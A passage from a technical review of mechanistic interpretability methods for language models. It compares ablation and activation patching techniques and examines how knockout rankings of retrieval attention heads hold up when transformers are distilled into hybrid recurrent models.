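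Zero can be far from a neutral output. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one, so a neutral value would be 2. Zero lies beyond the value for "false", and on the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues it corresponds to $\lambda=-2$ for the true statement. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore removes its evidence for the right answer and adds strong evidence for the wrong one. On the false statement, zeroing it makes the right answer more likely.

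Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by a misleading replacement "spoofing". To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. The table compares the main choices.

| Method | Replacement for the head's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros | How does the model do with this term deleted? |
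| Mean ablation | the head's average over many prompts | How does it do when the output no longer varies with the prompt? |
| Resample ablation | the output on a random other prompt | How does it do when the head's information belongs to another text? |
| Optimal ablation | the least damaging constant | How well could it do without this head's information about the prompt? |
| Activation patching | the output on a chosen, closely matched prompt | Does the head carry what distinguishes the two prompts? |

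On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as using the mean. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage in older measurements came from spoofing.

The order of the components changed too. The ranking by zeroing, the method used for the key-value rankings, correlated at 0.59 with the ranking by activation patching, compared with 0.83 for mean or resampling ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Bick and colleagues don't report a ranking with any other replacement, so we don't know how many of their top 20 heads would keep their places.

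However, zeroing measures exactly what an engineer needs to know before deleting a head without replacing it. It also avoids a problem with the other methods, which can remove too little. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Dictionary prompts all have the same format, so an average over them would preserve anything a head contributes to every prompt, such as a signal that the answer is a number. The model might need that contribution, but mean ablation would not measure its importance.

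### Copying an output from another prompt

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores the head's output, and substitutes it for the same head's output during a run on a second prompt. If the answer changes to the one that fits the first prompt, the head carries information that matters for choosing between the two answers.

With well-chosen prompts, copying a head's output from one prompt into another can separate two heads in a chain, which a knockout can't do. For example, two prompts can contain the same dictionary, with the entries present:50 and scallops:84, and differ only in the final question, which asks for scallops in one and present in the other. A Gather head that summarizes the entries can't attend to the question that follows them, so it produces the same summaries in both prompts, and swapping them changes nothing. The Aggregate head's output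 at the last position differs, so copying it from the "present" prompt into the "scallops" prompt should move the answer from 84 toward 50.

A second pair keeps the question about scallops but exchanges the two values in the dictionary. The summaries now differ too, and copying either head's output should change the answer. A head whose copied output changes the answer in both tests carries the selected value, while one whose output changes it only in the second helps prepare the entries.

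Patching doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two heads both deliver 84 and the experimenter patches only one, the other still delivers 84, and the model's answer may stay the same.

Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt can put the model in an unnatural state, even though every output comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose the model's normal states are the points within distance 1 of the center. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both normal states, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41. Something similar can happen when a head's output from one prompt is added to the residual stream from another.

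Grant and colleagues also measured such shifts in three common intervention methods. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a harmful case, which arises when researchers patch a single direction within an activation. Suppose direction $d$ differs by 2 between the prompts but has no effect on the answer, while direction $c$ affects the answer but never varies. Someone searching for a direction that controls the answer might settle on $v=(d+c)/\sqrt2$. Patching along $v$ changes the activation by

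$$(2d\cdot v)\,v=d+c$$

so $c$ moves by 1 and the answer may change, although $c$ carries no information about the prompt. Copying the whole activation would change it by $2d$, leaving $c$ alone and the answer as it was. Replacing a head's complete output is therefore safer in this respect than patching a direction that someone has searched for.

### Questions that need two lookups

The rankings by Bick and colleagues come from questions that need only one lookup, but real questions often need more. If a text says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice and then use her name to find the garden.

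One head can't do both steps in a single pass through the model. A head in layer 17 adds its result to the residual stream after computing its own queries and keys, so only later layers can use that result. Unless the model writes out the intermediate answer and reads it back, a two-step question therefore needs at least two heads for the lookups alone, the second in a later layer than the first. The top heads in a one-step ranking may include such a pair, but the ranking doesn't guarantee it.

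Kale and colleagues traced how twelve models answered such questions by copying the state at the last token from one story into another. They arranged the stories so that the model would give Alice's location in the second story if the copied state held her name, and the location from the first story if it already held the answer. The name became available before the answer, and attention layers did most of the conversion from name to answer. In models with attention in every layer, this conversion alone was spread over the equivalent of three to eight layers.

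They didn't rank heads by knockout, so their results can't be compared directly with the dictionary rankings. A direct test would use the same names and places in one-step and two-step questions, rank the heads separately for each type of question, and check whether the two-step list includes later-layer heads that are missing from the one-step list.

### Heads with more than one job

Zeroing a head stops everything it does, so the damage may come from a different function than the one it is named for. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, Wang and colleagues report that the induction heads pass later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, instead of supplying the next word. The later heads use that position to avoid the name. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup name movers do move names in other kinds of text, so "backup" describes their role in one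 task.

Overlapping roles can lead researchers to credit the wrong mechanism. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by the examples in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Some heads score high on both measures. After accounting for this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads are mainly responsible for learning from examples, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

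This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier finding that removing induction heads left three models at about 1% on such tasks. Some of the removed heads may also have been function-vector heads. Similarly, a head could rank high for key-value retrieval partly because it recognizes the instruction or the format of the dictionary. Repeating the knockout with a differently worded test would help show whether it does, as would blocking the head only at the last position, which Bick and colleagues did in Zamba2-7B.

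### Finding a component and changing it

Even a correctly located component may not be the best place to change the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for stored facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used a form of activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact, then edited the weights of various layers to make the model give a different answer. The patching results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit.

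Patching shows where information passes on its way to the answer, while an edit succeeds wherever new weights can override that information. A fact may pass through layer 15 and still be easy to override in layer 6.

The evidence on retrieval heads is mixed. Training them directly worked well in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Ma and Okazaki's experiment on Qwen3-8B, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads. An engineer deciding where to keep attention can reasonably take candidates from a knockout ranking, but finding out whether they are the best candidates requires building models that keep attention elsewhere and comparing them.

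### What a sound claim would need

If Llama-3.2-3B looks up dictionary entries with its 20 top-ranked heads, then removing them on new prompts should hurt performance far more than removing 20 random heads from the same layers, whether the heads' outputs are replaced with zero or an average. The two patching tests should identify which of the 20 carry the selected value and which prepare the entries. Differently worded prompts should give similar results.

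The researchers would then have to look for backups among the other 652 heads. Testing each on 1,000 prompts with the top 20 removed means running 652,000 prompts, slightly fewer than the original ranking required. Accuracy may already be so close to chance that removing another head can barely lower it. In that case, they could use shorter dictionaries, or measure the margin between the right value and the highest-scoring wrong one instead of counting correct answers. Pruning the model first, as in the MMLU experiment, removes possible backups before the test.

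Even if the 20 heads were shown to be sufficient, they could leave out backups that the model uses when other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues compared their full 26-head account of the Mary-and-John task with a smaller one that left out the backups. Mary's average lead was 3.56 in the intact model. The smaller set came within 0.1 of that, while the full set missed it by 0.46. The smaller set stopped doing well only when they removed the name movers from both it and the model, which still did well because of its backups.

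They therefore ask that a proposed set of heads behave like the whole model whenever any of the set's heads are removed from both. Their own 26 heads failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for the worst removals found a mismatch of 3.09. Twenty heads have about a million subsets, too many to test at 1,000 prompts each, so researchers making a careful claim about Llama-3.2-3B would have to say which removals they tried.

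## Keeping the top-ranked heads and replacing the rest

One way to test a knockout ranking is to build a model based on it. In 2025, Bick and colleagues suggested keeping attention in the layers where a transformer's strong Gather and Aggregate heads appear, and distilling everything else into recurrent layers. Their ICML 2026 paper applies the idea to individual heads, in a method they call retrieval-aware distillation. With this method, Llama-3.2-1B keeps most of its retrieval ability with only ten of its 512 attention heads.

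### A ranking with a long flat tail

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads. Bick and colleagues ablated the heads one at a time on the dictionary test and published the 40 whose removal left the lowest accuracy. Removing head 25 of layer 9 (L9H25) lowers accuracy the most, to 6.1%. Removing L4H4 leaves 9.2%, and removing L10H26 leaves 12.3%. The differences further down the list are smaller. Removing the tenth head alone leaves 15.0%, the twentieth 16.8% and the fortieth 18.1%.

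These numbers are strangely low, because the intact model scores 99.3% on key-value retrieval elsewhere in the same paper. If it started from 99.3% here too, removing any one of 40 heads would lower its accuracy by more than 80 points. The ranking probably comes from a harder version of the test, perhaps with longer dictionaries or a more awkward prompt ending, on which even the intact model gets little more than 18% right. Removing L9H25 would then lower accuracy by about 12 points, or two-thirds of the intact model's score, and removing the twentieth head would lower it by one or two points.

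The lower-ranked heads have such similar scores that the cutoff is partly arbitrary. The heads ranked 20th and 21st, L6H31 and L8H21, tie at 16.8%, but only L6H31 went into the set of 20. If each result comes from a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and only the first five heads are clearly ahead of the twentieth. The cutoff for the set of ten is also partly arbitrary, since the tenth and eleventh heads differ by 0.3 points.

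### Turning the other heads into recurrent ones

To build a student, Bick and colleagues copy the top $k$ heads from the teacher and put Mamba-2 heads in place of the rest. A layer can then contain both kinds, and their outputs may differ in size. A small component called an adapter therefore rescales the attention output to match the recurrent one:

$$\tilde a=\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sigma_a+\epsilon}\,(\sigma_s+\epsilon)+\mu_s$$

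Here $a$ is the joined output of the layer's attention heads at one position, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries. $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the same quantities for the recurrent output, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\sigma_a$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_s$ is 2, the adapter multiplies the standard deviation of the attention output by four. The adapter has no learned parameters, and its output then goes through the layer's usual output matrix.

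During the first training stage, which matches the outputs of the teacher's layers, the copied heads serve as fixed points of reference. In the second, the whole student learns to predict like the teacher by minimizing

$$-\sum_t\sum_w p_T(w\mid x_{\le t})\,\log p_S(w\mid x_{\le t})$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token $w$. The two stages together use 12 billion tokens, half from educational web pages and half from mathematical text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. MOHAWK, the older distillation recipe that they adapted, begins with another stage that aligns the student's matrices with the teacher's. They leave it out because the copied heads already fit the teacher's residual stream.

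The second stage also trains the kept heads. They start as exact copies of the teacher's heads, but training can change both what they attend to and what they output.

For Llama-3.2-1B, Bick and colleagues ran this stage with two teachers, the instruction-tuned version of the same model and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Teacher size mattered for Llama but had little effect on a student made from a Qwen-2.5 model. They suggest this is because Llama-3.2-1B was itself distilled from a larger model, while Qwen was trained on raw text. A stronger teacher could hide some of the harm done by the conversion, since coverage compares the student with the one-billion-parameter original. They therefore also distilled a student that kept all its attention, to see whether the larger teacher added abilities by itself.

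### How much ten heads recover

A student with no attention heads gets 13.2% on key-value retrieval, and its coverage on the five retrieval-heavy tests is about 50%. Keeping ten heads raises these figures to 99.0% and 95.0%. The table gives the individual scores in percent, with LAMBADA reported as accuracy instead of perplexity.

| Heads kept | LAMBADA | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Key-value | Coverage |
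|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (teacher) | 60.1 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 95.0 |

The first ten heads add about 45 points of coverage, and the next ten add 0.8. On the knowledge tests, the ten-head student reaches 101.3% of its teacher's mean score, but the student with no attention does about as well, so the score isn't due to the kept heads.

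Coverage overstates the recovery because its five-test average includes key-value retrieval, the test used to select the heads. That test accounts for roughly three-fifths of the rise in coverage from 50% to 95%. Without it, coverage would rise from about two-thirds to 92.7%.

The GSM8K score also lifts the average. The ten-head student solves more of these mathematics problems than its teacher, probably because half of its training text was mathematical. On LAMBADA, MMLU and SWDE, it keeps 90% to 92% of the teacher's score. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the student's 42.1 is 17.1 points above chance. The teacher scores 21.0 points above chance, so the student has lost nearly a fifth of that margin.

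Even so, this is a large recovery for 2% of the heads. It is also much better evidence for sufficiency than the masking experiment, because the ten heads are this student's only attention, while the pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 16 complete attention layers. Bick and colleagues caution that they tested only models below three billion parameters, and that questions needing several lookups may rely on heads the dictionary test doesn't find. Because the training sequences were short, the results also provide little evidence about long documents.

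They also support the ranking with perplexity, which they tracked over the first 5,000 training steps in students with different numbers of kept heads. Most of the improvement came with the first 10 to 20 heads. But they always added heads in ranked order, and the first ten heads on any list might bring the largest gain, because adding attention helps a model most when it has none.

### Shrinking the recurrent memory

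If the kept heads handle retrieval, the recurrent layers should need less memory. Bick and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 20 attention heads and reducing the state size of the recurrent heads from 64 to 4. A recurrent head stores 64 numbers for each unit of state size, so its memory shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 256.

| State size | Key-value | SWDE | MMLU | Coverage, retrieval-heavy | Coverage, knowledge |
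|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| 32 | 97.0 | 71.8 | 41.6 | 93.3 | 99.5 |
| 16 | 95.4 | 71.0 | 40.3 | 92.1 | 99.3 |
| 8 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 | 102.1 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 69.0 | 37.0 | 81.0 | 101.0 |

They conclude that cutting the state size eightfold does little harm, which is true of the knowledge tests and SWDE. But key-value retrieval falls by 9 points at a state size of 8 and by 27 at a state size of 4, while SWDE falls by only 1.5 and 3.5. This suggests that the 20 attention heads don't do the whole lookup by themselves. If they did, a smaller recurrent memory shouldn't hurt key-value retrieval more than the other tests.

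The recurrent heads may be doing some of the gathering. Summarizing "scallops:84" requires only the last few tokens, so a layer with a fixed-size memory could do it well if it keeps neighboring entries separate. A smaller state would mix the entries before any attention head could read them. This is a guess that researchers could test by copying the recurrent heads' outputs between prompts with different dictionaries.

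The test also lacks a comparison with other hybrids. Students that keep every fourth attention layer might tolerate small states equally well. If so, small states would be enough because the student keeps some attention, not because it keeps the top-ranked heads.

The reduction does save memory. With 2 bytes per number and 64 numbers in each key, each value and each unit of state, Bick and colleagues calculate

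$$M(L)=\underbrace{2\cdot 64\,N_{\text{rec}}\,s}_{\text{recurrent state}}+\underbrace{4\cdot 64\,N_{\text{kv}}\,L}_{\text{KV cache}}\quad\text{bytes}$$

for a text of $L$ tokens, where $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of recurrent heads, $s$ the state size and $N_{\text{kv}}$ the number of separate sets of keys and values. Ten kept heads need 2.5 KB of cache per token, compared with 32 KB for the teacher. The kept heads are 2% of the original number but take 8% of the cache, because in the teacher four heads share each set of keys and values. In the student, every kept head has its own.

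They estimate that at 4,096 tokens the retrieval-aware student needs about 11 MB of memory and a hybrid with a quarter of the attention layers needs 36 MB. But the 11 MB estimate seems to combine two different students. It counts ten attention heads and a state size of 8, while the state-size test used 20 heads, and its count of 492 recurrent heads also belongs to the student with 20. By the same formula, a student with 20 heads and a state size of 8 needs about 21 MB, and its coverage is 90.0%. A student with ten heads and a state size of 64, apparently the one that reached 95.0%, needs about 14 MB. Both still use less memory than the hybrid, but by a factor of 1.7 or 2.5 instead of 3.3.

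The abstract's figure of five to six times less memory includes comparisons at very short lengths. At 128 tokens the cache is tiny, and nearly all the saving comes from the smaller state. With a state size of 64, the ten-head student would use slightly more memory than the layer-wise hybrid at that length.

### Which heads the student needs

Even if the retained heads are sufficient, the student may use them differently from the teacher, so Bick and colleagues repeated the single-head knockouts on the student with 20 attention heads. The middle column of the table below lists the teacher's heads in each layer by importance, with their ranks in brackets. The student's attention heads have new numbers starting from 0 in each layer, and the last column gives the accuracy, in percent, after separately removing heads 0, 1 and 2.

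| Layer | Heads kept from the teacher (rank) | Student's accuracy without head 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H20 (4), H7 (17) | 0.7, 89.1 |
| 1 | H28 (13) | 68.9 |
| 3 | H29 (18) | 79.1 |
| 4 | H4 (2), H26 (14) | 79.8, 80.6 |
| 5 | H5 (10), H18 (15), H31 (16) | 64.2, 81.4, 66.3 |
| 6 | H31 (20) | 89.0 |
| 7 | H22 (8), H13 (11) | 77.9, 9.3 |
| 8 | H20 (5), H19 (6), H16 (7) | 0.1, 0.5, 36.0 |
| 9 | H25 (1) | 33.3 |
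| 10 | H26 (3), H20 (9), H9 (19) | 58.9, 2.8, 81.8 |
| 11 | H8 (12) | 82.0 |

The 11 heads that count as critical under the study's 70% threshold are not equally important. Removing any one of seven heads leaves 36% or less, so those seven would be critical under any reasonable threshold. Removing any one of the other four leaves between 59% and 69%.

Five of the 492 recurrent heads (1%) fall below the threshold, compared with 55% of the attention heads, and Bick and colleagues conclude that retrieval has stayed in the attention heads. The contrast is real, but its size depends on the threshold. Ablating an attention head never leaves an accuracy between 69% and 77%, so raising the threshold to 77.5% still gives 11 critical attention heads, but it increases the number of critical recurrent heads from five to at least 20 (the paper lists only 20). Lowering the threshold to 50% leaves seven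 critical attention heads and one critical recurrent head.

Choosing between these thresholds is hard without knowing the intact student's score on the same prompts. If it scored 99.3%, as in the benchmark results, a recurrent head whose removal lowers the score to 77% surely matters, because that is a drop of 22 points. If the knockouts used a harder test, on which the intact student scores about 80%, the drop is only about 3 points, and much of it could be sampling noise. Similarly, removing either layer-4 head lowers the score by almost 20 points in the first case and not at all in the second.

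The 70% threshold doesn't work for the teacher either. Ablating any one of the 40 published teacher heads leaves a score below 20%, so all 40 would count as critical. If the intact teacher scored only a little over 18%, the other 472 would count too. So it would be wrong to say that conversion reduced the number of critical heads from 40 to 11.

Removing head 22 of layer 9, a recurrent head, leaves only 1.6%, so it stands out whatever threshold is used. Removing L9H25, the teacher's top head, which is in the same layer, leaves 33.3%. The recurrent head might gather dictionary entries for the attention heads in layer 10, or it might supply something more general that later layers need. A knockout can't distinguish these possibilities.

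The labels of the recurrent heads are also puzzling. One of the five critical ones is head 13 of layer 7, but L7H13 is the teacher's eleventh-ranked head, which should have stayed as attention. Renumbering the recurrent heads within each layer doesn't explain this, because the five also include head 31 of layer 8, and the 29 recurrent heads left in that layer would be numbered 0 to 28. Perhaps the student has a recurrent version of all 512 heads and runs the 20 attention heads alongside them. Layer 7 would then contain both versions of head 13, and the conversion would add attention heads to a recurrent model more than it would replace single heads.

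### Whether the order survives

The teacher's two top-ranked heads can be tracked unambiguously. L9H25, the only attention head kept in its layer, drops from first to sixth, or to seventh if recurrent heads are included. L4H4 drops from second to 14th or 15th and is no longer critical by the 70% threshold.

For the order of all 20 heads, a convenient measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $d_h$ for the difference between head $h$'s ranks in the teacher and in the student,

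$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad n=20,\quad n(n^2-1)=7980$$

This requires matching each student head with a teacher head, and in four layers the match depends on how Bick and colleagues renumbered the student's heads. They may have numbered them by importance, so that head 0 is the layer's highest-ranked head, or by their original position in the layer. Both are natural ways to write the program, and the paper doesn't specify which they used.

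The numbering makes a large difference in layer 0, where the teacher's heads rank 4th (H20) and 17th (H7), and the student's heads 0 and 1 rank 3rd and 20th. If the numbering follows importance, head 0 is H20, which went from 4th to 3rd, and head 1 is H7, which went from 17th to 20th. The layer then adds $1^2+3^2=10$ to the sum. If the numbering follows position, head 0 is H7, which went from 17th to 3rd, and head 1 is H20, which went from 4th to 20th. The layer then adds $14^2+16^2=452$.

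Over all 20 heads, the sum is 422 for numbering by importance and 1,134 for numbering by position, so

$$\rho_{\text{importance}}=1-\frac{6\times 422}{7980}\approx 0.68,\qquad \rho_{\text{position}}=1-\frac{6\times 1134}{7980}\approx 0.15$$

A correlation of 0.68 would mean that the heads rank in mostly the same order in the student as in the teacher, apart from a few big moves such as L4H4's. With a correlation of 0.15, a head's rank in the teacher would be almost useless for predicting its rank in the student. The published accuracies are compatible with either correlation. Nearly all of the difference between the two correlations comes from layers 0 and 10.

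Twelve heads are the same under both numberings: the single heads in layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, the two in layer 4, the three in layer 5, and the middle heads of layers 8 and 10 (L8H19 and L10H20). When only these twelve are ranked, the correlation between the two orders is 0.59. If the orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in twenty with twelve heads, so this is moderate evidence that part of the order carries over.

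Comparing the heads in groups of ten depends less on the numbering. Of the 11 attention heads that are critical in the student, seven or eight come from the teacher's top ten and three or four from its second ten. Eight of the 11 can be identified under either numbering, including L9H25, all three heads from layer 8, and L10H20. A high rank in the teacher seems to make a head more likely to stay critical, but with only ten heads in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

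Noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if conversion had changed nothing. The teacher's heads from rank 10 to rank 20 are only 1.8 points apart, so repeating the same knockouts on new prompts would shuffle them. Conversion could also have changed how much each head matters, because training altered the kept heads and most of the components that once supported or opposed them are gone. Any part of the reshuffle could come from noise, from these changes, or from a difference in difficulty between the two knockout tests.

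The best way to separate noise from change would be to run both models on the same prompts, at a dictionary size where each gets about 80% right, and then repeat this with a second set of prompts. The agreement between the teacher's two runs would be the baseline for the agreement between teacher and student.

### Keeping whole layers instead

A set of heads can be sufficient for retrieval even if other sets would work as well. Bick and colleagues compared their ten-head student with hybrids that keep whole attention layers at regular intervals, the usual practice when the heads haven't been ranked. Four layers contain 128 heads and three contain 96. The next table also shows how many of the teacher's ten highest-ranked heads each hybrid happens to keep.

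| Attention kept | Heads | From the top ten | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2, 6, 10, 14 | 128 | 2 | 98.3 |
| Layers 0, 5, 10, 15 | 128 | 4 | 97.8 |
| Layers 0, 4, 8, 12 | 128 | 5 | 96.3 |
| Layers 4, 9, 14 | 96 | 2 | 95.5 |
| Ten top-ranked heads | 10 | 10 | 95.0 |
| Layers 3, 7, 11, 15 | 128 | 1 | 92.9 |
| Layers 3, 8, 13 | 96 | 3 | 91.1 |
| Layers 2, 7, 12 | 96 | 1 | 90.5 |
| Layers 1, 5, 9, 13 | 128 | 2 | 89.3 |
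| Layers 1, 6, 11 | 96 | 0 | 82.1 |

The ten-head student does better than five of the nine layer-wise hybrids while keeping about a tenth as many heads. This is the strongest argument for using the ranking in practice, because an engineer who picks layers at regular intervals can easily pick badly and can't tell before training.

The ranking is a weaker guide to which layers matter. Bick and colleagues note that the best three-layer hybrid, which keeps attention in layers 4, 9 and 14, includes both L4H4 and L9H25. But the hybrid that keeps layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 reaches only 89.3%, even though it has more attention in total and also includes L9H25, the top-ranked head. The best hybrid keeps layers 2, 6, 10 and 14, which contain neither of the two leading heads. It scores higher than the ten-head student on all five retrieval-heavy tests.

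Averages give the ranking some support. The three hybrids with no more than one of the top ten heads have a mean coverage of 88.5%, and the six with two or more have 94.7%. The difference is sharper for layers 4 and 10, which contain the teacher's second- and third-ranked heads. All four hybrids with either layer reach at least 95.5%, while none of the other five gets above 92.9%. This pattern may be a coincidence, since it was noticed only after the nine results were in. If it holds up, layer 4 is useful to keep even though neither of its heads is critical in the 20-head student, where other components may compensate when one head is removed.

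Part of the variation comes from training rather than from which layers keep attention. Bick and colleagues also tried an annealed schedule, which reduces the share of layers with attention from half to a quarter and then an eighth. With attention left in layers 1, 5, 9 and 13, the student reached 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for the student that had attention in only those four layers from the start. Both students keep the same layers, so the schedule or chance accounts for the 3.3 points. Differences of that size between rows of the table therefore don't show that one choice of layers is better than another. Several runs of the same hybrid would show how much is chance.

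The worst hybrid in the table keeps attention in layers 1, 6 and 11, which contain none of the teacher's ten most important heads, yet it scores 97.6% on key-value retrieval. Some of its 96 attention heads, perhaps with help from the recurrent ones, must have learned to do the lookup during training. The top ten heads therefore aren't indispensable even for the test used to select them, at least when plenty of other attention remains. The same student scores only 50.9% on SWDE and 18.5% on GSM8K, far below its teacher's 78.6% and 33.1%, so near-perfect key-value retrieval doesn't guarantee good retrieval elsewhere.

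These comparisons can't show whether ten other heads would have done as well, because every layer-wise hybrid keeps more than six times as many. Bick and colleagues don't report a student with ten random heads or the ten lowest-ranked. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a different ranking with random selection. With a quarter of its heads kept, Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.7% on simple needle tests when they were the top-ranked heads, 87.1% when they were random but spread evenly over the layers, and 59.4% when they were drawn at random from the whole model.

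In that experiment, spreading attention unevenly across the layers caused most of the harm, and the choice of heads within each layer mattered less. The ten heads kept in Llama-3.2-1B come from seven layers, so the fairest controls would keep ten other heads from those layers, with the same number in each. If several such students reached about 95% coverage, the ranking would be useful more for choosing layers than for choosing heads.

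## Other tests of what a converted model needs

Retrieval-aware distillation copies chosen attention heads into the student, so researchers can track each one. They can't do this with Llamba-8B, because its developers replaced all the attention in its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, with Mamba-2 layers. Yet Llamba-8B's retrieval also depends on a few heads, which are in the same two layers as the teacher's.

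### The same layers, different heads

When Bick and colleagues pruned the two models, the teacher's MMLU score depended on a Gather head (L16H22) and an Aggregate head (L17H24). The student's score depended on L16H10, L17H3 and L17H9, which are in the same layers but have different head numbers.

There is little reason to expect the head numbers to match, since heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Training that compares only the outputs of whole layers therefore can't distinguish a student that retrieves with head 24 from one that uses head 3 or splits retrieval between two heads. A head number carries over only if engineers copy the head's weights or match the heads one by one. If the student's three heads had been chosen at random within their layers, they would have missed both of the teacher's heads 91% of the time, so the mismatch is no evidence that retrieval moved.

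The matching layers are more informative, but the training partly explains the match. Distillation trains each student layer to reproduce the output of the teacher's layer at the same depth, so if the teacher's layer 17 delivers the answer letter, the student's layer 17 learns to do the same. Critical layers near the middle may also be common in such models. Falcon-Mamba-7B had no transformer teacher, yet its two critical layers are also near the middle, at 35 and 36 out of 64.

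Bick and colleagues describe the student's heads as individually weaker. In the pruned models, Llama keeps 97% of its full MMLU score with one Aggregate head, while Llamba-8B keeps 97% with two. The evidence from key-value retrieval is less clear. On 20-pair dictionaries, removing L17H24 from the complete teacher reduces its accuracy by 28%, and removing the student's top head, L17H31, reduces accuracy by about 25%. But L17H24 may not be the head the teacher needs most for this test. The ranking published under the teacher's name puts a head in layer 12 first, with accuracy falling to 42.1% when it is removed, although that ranking probably belongs to another model. Without a reliable ranking of the teacher's heads, these figures can't show how much weaker the student's best head is.

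### Putting the teacher's layers back

In a second experiment, Bick and colleagues tested which of the teacher's layers are hard to imitate by training another version of Llamba-8B one layer at a time. Each recurrent layer received the output of one teacher layer and learned to reproduce the output of the teacher layer after it. They then assembled the layers without training them together. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

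Next they put the teacher's original layers back, one at a time and with no further training. Most of these swaps changed the MMLU score little or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only L17H24, one of that layer's 32 heads, with the rest of the layer still recurrent, raised the score to 44%. Adding L17H27 brought it to 50%, the same as restoring the whole layer.

Here the identity of a head does matter. L17H24 works inside the recurrent model because the layers around it learned to reproduce the outputs of the teacher's layers, so the head receives inputs in the same form as it did in the teacher.

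Like a single knockout, a single swap can miss parts that work together. If the recurrent versions of layers 16 and 17 were both too weak, restoring only one might not help. The gain from restoring layer 17 suggests that the recurrent layer 16 gathers well enough to be somewhat useful, but half of the 34-point gap remains. Restoring both layers together would show how much of the remaining gap comes from weak gathering.

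The swaps also can't show how much attention a fully trained student needs. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention, which is better than the layer-by-layer version with layer 17 restored. Training the whole model evidently compensated for a weakness that had looked like a firm limit, but not for every kind of retrieval. The finished model still scores only 20% on SWDE, compared with its teacher's 91%.

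### How HydraHead ranks heads

In HydraHead, Tan and colleagues rank single heads in the original transformer, as in a knockout ranking, but use activation patching. Their model is Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They start from needle tests with 4,000 tokens of context. For each prompt $x$, they make a second prompt $x'$ in which the needle has a different value of the same type and length. The model's lead for the right answer is

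$$m=\frac{\sum_j\lambda^j\left(z_j[a_j^+]-z_j[a_j^-]\right)}{\sum_j\lambda^j},\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

where $z_j$ holds the logits at position $j$ of the answer, $a_j^+$ is the correct token there and $a_j^-$ the token from the altered needle. The weights $\lambda^j$ give the answer's first tokens slightly more influence.

They then replace one head's output with its output on $x'$ and measure how much of the lead disappears:

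$$E_h=\frac{m(x)-m(x;\,h\leftarrow x')}{m(x)-m(x')}$$

If the lead is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the altered one, and patching a head reduces the 6 to 5.4, then $E_h=0.6/12=0.05$. During patching, all later attention outputs are held at their values from the original run, so later heads can't compensate, but later MLPs can still respond.

Holding the later heads fixed would also hide the effect of a Gather head, which reaches the answer only through them. Tan and colleagues therefore add a second step to look for heads that feed the ones already found. They change only what a candidate head sends to those heads and record how far the lead falls. They then repeat the search from the newly found heads, and report finding almost nothing new after about two rounds.

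A head's retrieval score is the larger of its direct and indirect effects, multiplied by the share of five needle tests in which that effect reaches 0.01. For example, a head with an effect of 0.05 that reaches the threshold in three of the five tests scores 0.03. Because the method allows for several abilities, it rescales the retrieval score, averages it with a similar score for general ability, and ranks the heads by the average. The highest-ranked heads keep full attention, and the others become Gated DeltaNet heads.

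For retrieval, 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) reach the 0.01 threshold, and 407 are below 0.005. The layers that Tan and colleagues list as containing both critical and replaceable heads are all between 19 and 27, in the last third of the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, which also has 28 layers, nine of the top ten heads by knockout are in layers 9 to 15. Both the models and the methods differ, and measuring the direct effect on the output favors late heads.

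### Which heads, and how many

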